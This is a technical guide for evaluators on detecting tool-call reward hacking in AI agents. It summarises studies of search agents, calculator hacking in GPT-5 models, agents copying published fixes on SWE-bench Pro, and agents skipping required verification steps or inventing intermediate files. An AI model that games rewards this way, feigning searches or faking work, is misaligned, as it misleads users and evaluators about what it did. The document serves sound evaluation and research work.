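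| Skips a required check | One missing call is within normal variation | Look for each required step in the log |

### Relying on one tool

Ma and colleagues looked for tool-call hacking in DeepResearcher, an existing web research agent whose reward depends only on format and correct answers. They found that the normalised entropy of its tool choice fell during training. For a fair comparison with their own agent, they also trained DeepResearcher+, a version with more tools, including a search tool that returns page titles and snippets, a browser that reads whole pages, and a tool that summarises facts from a knowledge graph.

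DeepResearcher+ sent 94.6% of its calls to the search tool and 3.2% to the browser, or about 30 searches for every page it opened. Those shares give an entropy of about 0.2 on the scale where 1 means equal use of all tools.

Despite this, accuracy was similar. Averaged over seven datasets and judged by a language model, it was 60.2% for DeepResearcher+ and 61.8% for the original. Ma and colleagues interpret the behavior as severe tool-call hacking, but that seems too strong. Snippets are enough to answer many factual questions, and an agent that reads only snippets may still be using what it reads. The entropy shows that the agent never learned what the browser was for, which is a good reason to investigate further.

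Ma and colleagues' own agent, trained with a method they call Proof-of-Use, averaged 67.4% with the same kinds of tools, so there was more to gain from them. Part of its 7.2-point lead over DeepResearcher+ may come from the scoring, because a language model judged the answers and this kind of judgement was also part of the agent's reward. On F1, which needs no judge, the lead is 4.6 points.

Adding a useless tool tests more directly whether an agent chooses tools for good reasons. Ma and colleagues did this with two sets of biomedical questions. DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8 on one and from 42.1 to 37.6 on the other, while the Proof-of-Use agent lost 1.7 and 0.4 points. An evaluator could also count the calls to the useless tool, which needs no gold call chain because every such call is wasted.

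### Altering what the tool returned

Proof-of-Use rewards an agent when its judgement of a tool result depends on the content of that result. In each episode, the training software picks one of these judgements and alters the evidence behind it. Suppose the agent is looking for a film director's birthplace and the third of five passages names Ghent.

1. The agent marks the result as helpful and cites the third passage. The software records the probability that the model gave to "yes", say 0.90.
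2. The software replaces the text of the third passage with something off-topic, such as advice on bicycle repair, and leaves the other four alone.
3. The model reads the altered result, and the software records the new probability of "yes".
4. The agent's reward for this step is the size of the fall. If the probability drops to 0.20, the reward is 0.70. An agent that says "yes" to everything might only drop to 0.88, for a reward of 0.02.

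If the agent marked the result as unhelpful, the software does the reverse. It replaces a random passage with text that another language model wrote to look relevant, and the reward is the rise in the probability of "yes". Both cases fit one formula:

reward = s × (q′ − q)

Here q and q′ are the probabilities of "yes" before and after the alteration, and s is −1 if the agent had said "yes" and +1 if it had said "no". Altering two steps per episode instead of one made training more stable and produced a better final agent.

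This reward covers only the agent's verdict on the evidence. An agent could learn to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones, give the right verdict every time, and still answer from memory. Ma and colleagues add another reward based on a language model's check of whether the cited passages support the answer, but a memorised answer that happens to agree with the passages would pass. The paper's definition of tool-call hacking is stricter than either reward, since it depends on whether the reasoning or the answer changes when the evidence does.

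Ma and colleagues tried something closer to that definition on finished agents. They replaced the text of a tool result with the word "content" and kept its structure. DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next step. The Proof-of-Use agent marked the result as unhelpful and said it would try another tool. They report that this contrast was consistent, but they print only one example and give no rate, so it is unclear how often DeepResearcher behaves this way.

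For an evaluator who wants a rate, removing the evidence gives results that are easier to interpret than changing it. If one passage is changed from "Ghent" to "Bruges", an agent that remembers the right answer has good reason to distrust the passage. If it still answers "Ghent", it may have read the passage and rejected it. An agent that receives five empty passages should search again, report that it found nothing, or make clear that it is answering from memory. If it instead gives its old answer and cites an empty passage, it did not use the search to reach that answer.

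Agents also vary from run to run, so the evaluator needs to continue each episode with the original result as well:

effect = share of episodes that change course with altered results − share that change course with the original results

In this test, an agent changes course if it gives a different answer, searches again or admits that the evidence is missing. If it does so in 80 of 100 episodes with empty results and in 6 with the original ones, it clearly reads the results. If the figures are 9 and 6, the difference of 3 points is within the margin of error of about 7 points, so the test shows no sign that the results affect what the agent does.

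A new search counts as a response to the alteration because it may well recover the missing fact. Judged by its final answer alone, an agent that noticed the problem and fixed it would look as if it had ignored the alteration.

If the agent's training already included one kind of alteration, the evaluator should use a different kind, because an agent trained to react to off-topic passages may have learned to spot little else.

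### A browser used as a calculator

OpenAI found a different kind of empty search in ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic and behaves as though it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1.

This would look like diligence in the call counts, because it adds a web call to the log and lowers the share of answers given without any call. It might even raise the productive-call ratio, since the arithmetic may be correct and the answer may need it. The problem is that it misleads the user into believing the model looked something up. An evaluator can detect this by reading the calls, since a calculation contains arithmetic instead of search terms and returns no documents to cite.

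Williams and colleagues don't explain how GPT-5.1 learned this. A reward for using the web tool, whatever the model used it for, would be enough to teach it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". That name suggests another incentive, since a model that has only done a sum has no sources to cite.

The behaviour is rare in real use. Williams and colleagues measured 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 35.2, or about one in 2,800, for GPT-5.4. At the GPT-5.4 rate, if each case added one call, the average number of calls per response would rise by 0.00035, too little to show on a dashboard. Reading transcripts by hand wouldn't help much either. At that rate, a sample of 500 responses has only a 16% chance of containing a case, and a 95% chance requires about 8,500. Williams and colleagues had a language model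 label the responses, with access to the written reasoning behind them. Their sample for GPT-5.4 alone covered about 700,000 conversations.

They also tried to predict such rates before release. Their method takes real conversations with an older model, removes everything after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next response. An automated audit then searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5.1 after the fact and concluded that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before release.

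Predicting how often it would occur was much harder. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 21 times as high, their largest error for that model. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and ChatGPT's real software, and less to changes in what users asked. Tool use is especially hard to simulate because a tool's output depends on things outside the conversation.

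The most recent result also comes from simulated conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in them by GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. OpenAI has changed the simulation substantially since GPT-5.4, and its estimates for misaligned behaviour are now typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Calculator hacking has probably become rarer, but a rate from real use would be much better evidence, because the earlier simulation badly missed the rise in GPT-5.4.

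### Searches set off by a cue

An agent can also make useless calls because it has learned to respond to an irrelevant cue. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained agents on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for Python code. The reward depended only on the final answer. The researchers added a cue to every factual question but to none of the mathematics problems. The three cues were a tag resembling a web index label, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the answer between two markers. None of these cues has any bearing on whether a question needs a search.

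They then tested each agent on math problems twice, once with its cue and once without. The problems came from DeepMath, a set of hard problems, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Cue | Test | Search rate with cue | Search rate without | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index tag | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Web index tag | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
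| Reference tag | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 56.4% | 57.8% |
| Answer markers | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |
| Answer markers | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 48.8% | 57.4% |

The web index tag raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 points, the largest effect in the study, but accuracy barely changed. The agent could usually ignore what it found and still solve the problem. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the increase in searches.

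The searches probably don't fully explain why accuracy fell with the answer markers. Yang and colleagues gave the same instruction about markers to an agent trained without any cues, and its accuracy on DeepMath fell from 56.4% to 51.2%, although it hardly searched at all. The instruction itself therefore seems to make hard problems harder, which could account for 5.2 of the 8.6 points the cue-trained agent lost there. On GSM8K, the agent trained without cues lost nothing, so the instruction is a less likely explanation for the cue-trained agent's 11.8-point fall. But if the search rate is a share of questions, searches increased on only 9.5% of them, so something other than searching must have spoiled at least a few answers.

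This looks like a learned false association rather than reward hacking, because the needless searches didn't raise the reward. The agent had correctly learned that searching helps with factual questions, but in training the cue appeared on all of those questions and no others, and the reward didn't discourage the agent from relying on the cue to decide when to search. The distinction matters because you can fix a false association by changing the training questions, for example by putting the cue on both kinds, while a hack calls for a change to the reward. Changing the reward can also work here. When Yang and colleagues deducted 0.5 for each call that a language model judged unnecessary, the search rate on these tests fell to 0.3% or less.

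The false association formed only under certain conditions. When Yang and colleagues put cues that suggest programming on the mathematics problems, the agents ran little or no extra Python code on factual questions. They suspect this is because the agents never got better at the mathematics. Accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50% during training, while accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. The cue's meaning also mattered, since programming cues on the factual questions, which the agents did learn to answer, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. If this pattern holds more widely, an evaluator should start with the tools that an agent uses best and with prompt features that seem related to those tools. But the evidence comes from small, artificial training sets, and the competence explanation rests on a single pair of tasks.

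An ordinary test would miss the problem if its prompts didn't contain the cue. Without the web index tag, the agent searched on 0.9% of GSM8K problems. Even if 5% of prompts carried the tag, the overall search rate would rise by only about 2 points. Deployed agents receive many prompts built from templates, with headers, tags and formatting instructions, so it makes sense to compare tool use between templates. If it differs, running the same questions with and without the suspicious text will show whether the text is the cause, and 100 questions are enough to make an effect of 39 points obvious.

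### Useful calls that fetch the solution

The tests so far check only for calls that contribute nothing, so an agent whose calls contribute too much can pass them all and still be gaming its evaluation.

Coding benchmarks often consist of real bugs from public software projects. Developers fixed these bugs long ago, so the fixes are on the web and sometimes in the project's version history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes Cursor's audit of one such benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Cursor had a language model read the problem and full transcript for each of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without telling it which attempts had passed. The auditing model judged that the agent had retrieved the fix, rather than worked it out, in 63% of the successful attempts.

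Most of these agents found the published fix on the web (57% of all attempts) and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9% of attempts, the agent found the fix in the version history that came with the task.

Cursor then removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

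Retrieved fixes account for 63% of Opus's original score of 87.1%, or about 55 points, which leaves about 32 points of honest solutions. Opus still scored 73% without internet access, so it was evidently able to solve about three-quarters of the retrieved problems by itself. This assumes that it could still solve all the problems it had originally solved honestly. If blocking the web made the agent fail some of those, for instance because it couldn't read documentation, then it solved an even larger share of the retrieved problems by itself. The agent therefore often looked up a fix that it could have written.

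None of the call measures would have detected this. Finding a published fix takes a plausible number of calls, those calls return highly relevant text, and the agent uses it. The agent would even look exemplary if the evidence were altered, because its solution would change with whatever fix it found. These calls are a problem because the benchmark was supposed to measure whether the agent could repair the bug itself. In ordinary work, a developer would be glad if an agent found an existing fix. Jain makes the same point and doesn't recommend cutting off the internet in every test.

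An evaluation therefore has to compare scores with and without access, and the comparison can change its conclusions. With open access, Opus 4.8 at its highest setting scored 14.8 points more than Opus 4.6 on another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual. Without access, it scored only 6.0 points more, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared. Composer 2.5 matched GPT-5.4's best score of 79% with access but was 3.6 points behind without it.

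A model's gap can change with the test conditions. Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual at its highest effort setting and between 3.8 and 5.2 at the three lowest. Jain also reports that instructions to keep working without stopping led to more hacking attempts. Some of Cursor's copies of the tasks predated a correction in which SWE-bench's developers removed later history from theirs. An evaluator with newer copies might find a smaller gap, though most of the retrieval in this audit went through the web.

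### Skipping the checks

An agent can also game a long task by leaving out part of the work. Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks such as cleaning data and tracing faults in logs. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most common exploit, skipping required earlier work, made up 31% of the total. For example, an agent might leave out a verification step, or make up a plausible intermediate file and continue from it.

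Success rates don't show whether an agent used exploits. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 87.9% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on 88.5%, but o3 used exploits in 11.8% of runs.

Call counts are also a weak signal of reward hacking. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 calls on the standard tasks, so an agent that skips one check makes 11, which is well within normal variation. On harder versions of the tasks, the median was 23 calls, which makes a missing call even harder to notice. Every model also exploited the harder versions more often. The rate for o3 rose to 19.6%, and even Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.2%, although an increase that small could be chance.

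When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploit rates rose sharply at the fifth step. The agent can check its own work on the first four steps, but the fifth is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman suggests that an agent is more likely to take shortcuts when it can't check whether its honest work is good enough. If so, evaluators should look most closely for missing calls at steps like this.

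To find missing calls, an evaluator needs a list of the steps the task requires. The evaluator can then check that each step appears in the log and that its output is genuine. Thaman's software recomputes the output of earlier steps, so a made-up file fails even if its format is perfect. Thaman also tested a combination of stricter checks, protected grading files and reduced file access, which cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. These agents lost less than Opus 4.8 did on SWE-bench Pro when the shortcuts were blocked, partly because they had used them much less often.

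The rates come from fixed rules applied to the logs, such as whether the agent read a file that belongs to the grader. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and disagreed with three. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but that result is compatible with exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs. Since the rules flagged only 6.5% of runs on average, they could be missing nearly as many exploits as they catch.

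## Reading call measures beside outcome measures

An agent's call count can rise because the agent is learning to use its tools, and it can look ordinary even when the agent skips its checks. To tell such cases apart, an evaluator should compare the call measures with the training reward and a held-out outcome at each checkpoint.

### Why all three are needed

The table should list each term of the training reward separately, because a minor term can raise the total. Ideally, the held-out outcome should be measured with a scorer not used in the reward, because an agent that has learned to exploit the reward's scorer will also exploit it on new questions.

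*Beyond Outcome Reward*, which examined search agents trained only on exact match, also contains a good example of why the outcome matters. The researchers trained a second 3-billion-parameter agent in two stages. In the initial stage, it earned its reward whenever the right answer appeared somewhere in the text it retrieved, whatever it then answered. This is how it compared at the end of that stage with an agent trained on exact match:

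| | Trained on exact match | Trained on retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with no search, a repeated query or an invalid one | 23.4% | 14.6% |
| Episodes that retrieved the answer | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Exact match | 36.0% | 29.2% |

The agent trained on retrieval searched better by both measures but answered worse. When this stage ran past about 50 steps, exact match dropped abruptly while retrieval kept improving. Judged only by its reward and searches, the run would have looked like a success. The researchers used the drop as the signal to switch to a reward for correct answers, which raised exact match to 40.3%. When they switched later, the agent took much longer to recover.

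Leaving out the call measures causes a different problem, because it can hide a change in how an agent uses tools. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) trained an agent to answer questions about images, with a bonus for correct answers that used a tool successfully. The share of episodes with at least one tool call rose from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy improved only marginally. With only the reward and accuracy reported, this would have looked like modest progress.

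Without the reward data, the evaluator can see that calls have risen but not whether training rewards the extra calls. Calls can also rise because the search index got worse or someone raised the cap on calls.

A single checkpoint with flat reward or accuracy is weak evidence that learning has stalled, since Verma found that both measures trailed changes in the model by roughly 50 to 100 steps. This delay comes from a single set of runs, so it should be measured again in other setups. Under GRPO, Verma distinguishes a delay from a stall by the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same score. If nearly all groups have identical scores within them and held-out accuracy is also flat, the agent has probably stopped learning.

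### Common combinations

In this table, "up" and "down" mean changes larger than their margins of error, and "flat" means a smaller change.

| Reward | Held-out outcome | Calls | Precision | Likeliest explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Flat or up | The agent is learning to use its tools | See whether the gain is on questions that need several calls |
| Up | Up | Down | Up | The agent has become more efficient | Compare easy and hard questions separately |
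| Up | Up | Up | Down | Useful exploration with some waste, or a higher cap | Compute calls per correct answer under the old cap |
| Up | Flat | Up | Down | A reward term favours extra calls | Split the reward into its terms |
| Up | Flat | Up | Flat | The agent finds more evidence but doesn't use it | Alter the tool results and see whether the agent reacts |
| Up | Down | Up | Down | The agent is flooding its tools | Look at the share of episodes without an answer |
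| Up | Down | Down | Flat or up | The agent makes a token call and guesses | Look at the share of episodes with no call or one |
| Up | Down | Flat | Flat | The agent ignores its results, or training and testing differ | Alter the results, then run training questions through the test script |
| Flat | Flat | Up | Down | The tools got worse, or nothing discourages extra calls | Rerun an old checkpoint today |
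| Flat | Down | Up or down | Down | A tool is failing, or the test has changed | Read the error messages and rerun an old checkpoint |

A high precision score does not rule out perfunctory tool calls. Verma's one-query agent would probably have scored well, because a single sensible search is likely to return something relevant.

More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a failing tool can increase retries in the same week that a badly designed bonus increases searches.

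### A run with four checkpoints

In an example with invented numbers, a search agent earns 1 point for a right answer, plus 0.3 times the share of the needed facts that appear in its search results. Searches carry no penalty but are capped at 10. Answering a question requires 2.2 facts on average, and a search call counts as useful if it returns a needed fact that the agent didn't already have. The evaluator tests four checkpoints on the same 500 held-out questions.

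| Step | Training reward | Held-out accuracy | Calls per question | Precision | Useful calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 41.0% | 2.1 | 62% | 1.3 |
| 400 | 0.62 | 42.4% | 3.0 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 600 | 0.66 | 41.8% | 4.6 | 38% | 1.7 |
| 800 | 0.69 | 40.6% | 6.3 | 31% | 2.0 |

The margin of error on a difference between two of these accuracies is about 6 points, so accuracy has not measurably changed. Calls have tripled and precision has halved, so their product, shown in the last column, has risen by half. The agent finds more of what it needs despite the lower precision, but it makes 4.2 extra calls per question, of which only about 15% are useful.

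Dividing useful calls by 2.2 gives the share of needed facts found, which rose from 59% to 89%. If the training questions resemble the test questions, the reward's evidence term rose from 0.18 to 0.27. That accounts for the whole rise in reward, so the agent is earning more for evidence without giving more right answers.

The evaluator can conclude that the extra searches did not raise accuracy by more than about 6 points. The data don't establish that the searches were harmless, because a fall of 6 points would also fit. Comparing the same questions at both checkpoints narrows this down:

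| | Right at step 800 | Wrong at step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Right at step 200 | 165 | 40 |
| Wrong at step 200 | 38 | 257 |

The paired margin is about 3.5 points. The table also shows that 78 questions switched between right and wrong, even though the average barely changed. Some would have switched by chance, and retesting the step-200 checkpoint would show roughly how many.

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates the questions a model gets right only with a tool call from those it gets wrong only with one. For one of the two models tested, adding a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool increased both the gains and the losses from tool calls. That model called the tool more often whether or not it could have answered without the tool.

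This suggests which transcripts to read, preferably with the early and late attempts at a question next to each other:

- For the 40 questions that the agent now gets wrong, did a later search bring in a misleading fact?
- For the 38 that it now gets right, did the answer come from one of the extra searches?
- Among the 165 that it got right both times, start with the largest increases in calls. An agent that had its answer after two searches and made five more got nothing from them except a chance at the evidence bonus.
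- Among the 257 that it got wrong both times, start with the episodes that earned the full evidence bonus. The agent had the facts, so the failure came later.

Whether an agent answers before or after using its tools is also informative. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an agent with a bonus for tool use often wrote its answer before using its tools, and treated this as a sign of reward hacking. Calls made after the answer can still serve as a check, but only if the agent sometimes revises its answer.

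### Over-searching without reward hacking

Models also search too much when they show no sign of gaming anything. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions, half of which had no proper answer. The unanswerable ones asked about the future, rested on a false premise or were ambiguous, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" The right response was to say that the question had no proper answer.

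They measure waste in tokens per correctness (TPC):

TPC = total cost ÷ number of correct responses

cost of a question = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

If a model writes 200 tokens, reads 1,200 and searches twice, the weighted total for the question is 200 + 300 + 1,000 = 1,500. If every question has that total and the model answers three out of four correctly, TPC is 1,500 / 0.75 = 2,000.

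The weight of 500 seems too low. Xie and colleagues base it on prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million tokens written, but at those prices one search costs as much as writing about 8,300 tokens. Anyone using the measure should calculate the weight from their own prices.

In each row below, TPC rose steeply without any further training. Accuracy is the average over answerable and unanswerable questions.

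| What changed | Accuracy | TPC |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models got a search tool | 55.1% to 58.3% | 382 to 765 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini went from low to high reasoning effort | 60.4% to 60.0% | 517 to 1,492 |
| o4-mini's search cap went from 3 to 19 | 60.9% to 60.1% | 4,661 to 9,120 |
| Six models went from current Wikipedia to a noisy web crawl | 60.8% to 60.1% | 733 to 2,607 |

The small gain in the top row combines two opposite effects. Search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it reduced how often the models responded that an unanswerable question had no answer, from 54.7% to 47.7%. That harm would not appear in results from a test set with only answerable questions.

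The last row is the hardest to interpret when diagnosing reward hacking, because a worse search index multiplied TPC by 3.6 and left accuracy almost unchanged, as one would expect if an agent were padding its searches. TPC also counts the tokens a model writes, so part of the rise in the reasoning row may come from longer reasoning instead of more searches. TPC values are hard to compare between experiments too. o4-mini has a TPC of about 1,020 in the main comparison, with a cap of 10, but 7,490 in the cap experiment with a cap of 9.

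Xie and colleagues also counted unnecessary searches directly. For each question that a model got right, they stopped its searching at earlier points, made it answer, and found the smallest number of searches that still produced a correct answer. Six models averaged 0.620 searches where 0.364 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%. The excess ranged from 43% for Mistral-Small-24B to 85% for Llama-3.3-70B.

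By this count, about 59% of the searches were needed, which is close to the invented agent's precision at step 200 and well above its 31% at step 800. The two methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but a precision of 60% is compatible with ordinary over-searching. Xie and colleagues argue against any universal threshold, because a search that is wasteful in casual conversation may be worth making in medicine or law.

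### Faulty searches and faulty tools

Training on answers alone also leaves some search faults in place. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, almost a quarter of the 3-billion-parameter agent's episodes contained a missing, repeated or invalid search. Its reward depended only on exact match, so repeating a query earned no reward. A similar share of these faults in another agent is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking.

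The faults did go with worse results:

| | Episodes with a fault | Episodes without |
|---|---|---|
| 3B agent retrieved the answer | 43.2% | 64.5% |
| 7B agent retrieved the answer | 37.4% | 67.9% |
| 3B agent's exact match | 19.8% | 52.0% |
| 7B agent's exact match | 17.4% | 56.9% |

The 32-point exact-match gap for the 3B agent may be overstated. Weighted by the 23.4% of episodes that had faults, the retrieval figures average to 59.5%, as they should. The exact-match figures average to 44.5%, but *Beyond Outcome Reward* gives this agent's overall score as 36.0%. If that score and the 19.8% for episodes with a fault are both right, episodes without a fault scored about 41%, and the gap is 21 points.

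Only 33.3% of the 3B agent's retrieval failures and 19.6% of the 7B agent's contained any of these faults. In the rest, the agent sent well-formed, varied queries that didn't find the answer, so an evaluator who counts only duplicate and malformed calls will miss most retrieval failures.

Verma classified a search agent's wrong answers by where they went wrong. The right-hand column gives the inferred effect of each failure on the call measures.

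| Test set | Main failure | Likely effect on the call measures |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | The agent found the evidence but gave an imprecise answer | None |
| PopQA | The search engine missed pages on obscure subjects | Low precision, perhaps more searches |
| MuSiQue | The agent did not link enough searches together | Low count, possibly with good precision |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, late in training | "Lazy collapse" | Falling count |

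On PopQA, Verma's agent scored 18.5%, compared with a published 43.5% for a smaller Search-R1 agent. On Natural Questions, it scored 33.3%, compared with 40.6%. Verma suggests a better search engine for PopQA and stricter answer extraction for Natural Questions. Neither fix involves the reward for searching, so someone who treated both gaps as reward hacking would have wrongly changed that reward.

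Tool errors can raise or lower the number of calls. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) gave agents tools with temporary faults and examined 808 cases in which one agent handled the fault badly. In 53% of them, the agent made another wrong call, typically to the same tool with slightly different arguments. In the other 47%, it made no call and often told the user to try again later. Training with varied faults reduced the failures to 702, and the share with no call fell to 34%. These shares imply that wrong calls rose from about 430 to about 460, so an agent can handle errors better overall and still make more wrong calls.

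Verma also lists faults in the training setup that make the reward rise while the held-out score falls. The software may be training the model on retrieved text as well as on the model's own words, which makes the model start to recite passages. Or the training and test programs may format the prompt differently, and a sign of this is malformed output that is common in testing and absent in training. Both faults are much easier to rule out than reward hacking, so they are worth checking early.

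### Confirming a suspicion

Reading transcripts is the natural starting point, and a small sample is enough to find common behaviour. If something happens in 10% of episodes, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one case. Shuffling early and late episodes together and hiding the step numbers helps reduce bias, because a reader who expects waste at step 800 will tend to find it.

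For larger samples, a language model can do the labelling if the evaluator checks its labels against people's. Xie and colleagues compared their judge with one human annotator on 100 responses to unanswerable questions, and the two agreed on 84. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, only the judge labelled the response as declining to answer, and in the other 6 only the human did, so the judge's rate of declined answers was 4 percentage points higher. Xie and colleagues consider this acceptable because it doesn't favour any particular model, but all 100 responses came from GPT-4o-mini, so the check can't show whether the judge treats other models the same way.

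An evaluator can correct for a judge's known errors:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the precision figures in the four-checkpoint run came from a judge that flagged 38% of calls as useless at step 200 and 69% at step 800. On a hand-labelled sample, the judge catches 90% of useless calls and wrongly flags 15% of useful ones. Correcting for these errors changes the useless shares to 31% and 72%, so precision actually fell from 69% to 28%. The hand-labelled sample has to include calls from both checkpoints, since a judge may make more mistakes on the later agent's unfamiliar behaviour.

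The strongest test is to train again without the suspected reward term. The evaluator can first rescore the logged training episodes without that term, which takes less compute. If attempts with more calls tended to score higher than other attempts at the same question under the original reward, but not after rescoring, the term was encouraging extra calls.

In the invented run, the full test would start from step 200, before most of the increase, with the evidence term set to zero and everything else unchanged. A second run would continue from the same point with the original reward. If calls stay near 2 without the evidence term and climb towards 6 with it, the term is responsible. If they climb in both runs, something else is the cause, such as the lack of a penalty on searches or the index. Starting from step 800 would be less informative, because an agent that already searches too much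 may keep doing so when nothing discourages it.

The chemistry experiment in *One Policy Is Enough* is a good example to follow because the researchers trained the same starting model with each reward. When the gap is as wide as theirs, between 18 calls and 3, one or two runs per reward are usually enough to establish the difference in call count. Detecting an effect on accuracy takes many more runs, but accuracy is still worth measuring. If it falls when the evidence term is removed, the term was improving accuracy as well as encouraging wasted calls.

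### Finding the onset automatically

An evaluator who suspects reward hacking will also want to know when it began, so they can return to an earlier checkpoint. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an AI agent could identify when hacking began from training logs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write answers, which a language-model judge scored against a rubric. In each run, they planted one flaw in the scoring by adding 0.5 to the score of any answer with a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise.

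The researchers planted the flaw, so they could compute the score with and without it. They placed the onset at the earliest step where the average gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common result as the reference, and kept the full range as a measure of uncertainty.

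The investigating agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but had no information about the planted flaw. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed a shortcut, wrote code to count how often the shortcut appeared, and narrowed down the step at which it started to become much more common.

| Planted feature and task | Reference onset | Range | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
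| Self-praise, following instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |
| Certain words, following instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| Certain layout, following instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| Certain words, health advice | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Blessings, health advice | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| Self-praise, health advice | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |

The estimates were off by an average of 20 steps per run. The layout run, where the onset was gradual, accounted for 82 of the 120 steps of total error. The total error was 11 steps when measured from the nearest end of each range. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, missed three of the six runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to comparison over time, since a single answer with a little self-praise doesn't look suspicious.

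The same approach should suit tool-call logs, where a program can count many of the relevant features directly. But these models used no tools, each run had a single planted flaw, and all six runs contained reward hacking. The results therefore provide little evidence about false alarms, which would be the main worry with tool calls because honest agents often change how they search.

### What to report

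An evaluation report should let a reader recompute the call measures and judge how far to trust them. This is what it might contain for the invented run, with a few more invented details:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | The unit, and how failed and repeated calls count | One query is one call. Failed calls count. A call is useful if it returns a needed fact for the first time |
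| Baseline | Which agent, in which software | The step-200 checkpoint, with the same software, search index and test script |
| Sample size | Questions, attempts and training runs | 500 questions, one attempt each, one training run |
| Budget cap | The limit, and how often episodes reach it | 10 calls, reached in 1% of episodes at step 200 and 12% at step 800 |
| Distribution | Median and tails as well as the mean | Mean 2.1 to 6.3, median 2 to 6, episodes with at most one call 30% to 2% |
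| Outcome | The score, the scorer and the margin of error | Exact match 41.0% to 40.6%, a paired change of −0.4 ± 3.5 points |

If a language model labelled the calls, the report should also give the model's error rates and explain how the transcripts to read were chosen.

The finding should claim only what the tests support. From the four checkpoints, the evaluator could report that the agent tripled its searches with no detectable gain in accuracy, and that the evidence term accounts for the rise in its reward. The evaluator would need the rerun to claim that the evidence term caused the extra searches.

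## Rewarding or penalising the number of calls

When an agent makes too many or too few tool calls, developers often add a measure of its calls to the reward. This can correct the behaviour, but it also makes the measure less useful to an evaluator, because training now pushes the agent to score well on it whether or not the agent works any better.

### A fixed price per call

The simplest version deducts a fixed amount, λ, for every call:

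reward = correctness − λ × calls

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the agent answers a certain kind of question correctly 40% of the time from memory and 70% of the time after two searches.

| Penalty per call | Average reward from memory | Average reward after two searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

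The break-even penalty is 0.15, the gain in accuracy divided by the number of calls. Above that, the agent gets a higher reward by not searching, even though its accuracy falls by 30 points. The break-even point differs between questions, so any single penalty will be too high for some and too low for others. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, defines an efficient agent as one that calls a tool when the expected reduction in error justifies the resources used, which is not always the agent with the fewest calls.

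*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) derives a similar condition for agents that answer questions about video. If a wrong answer costs η points instead of scoring 0, every tool is a worse choice than answering directly when

largest gain in accuracy from any tool < λ × cost of the cheapest call ÷ (1 + η)

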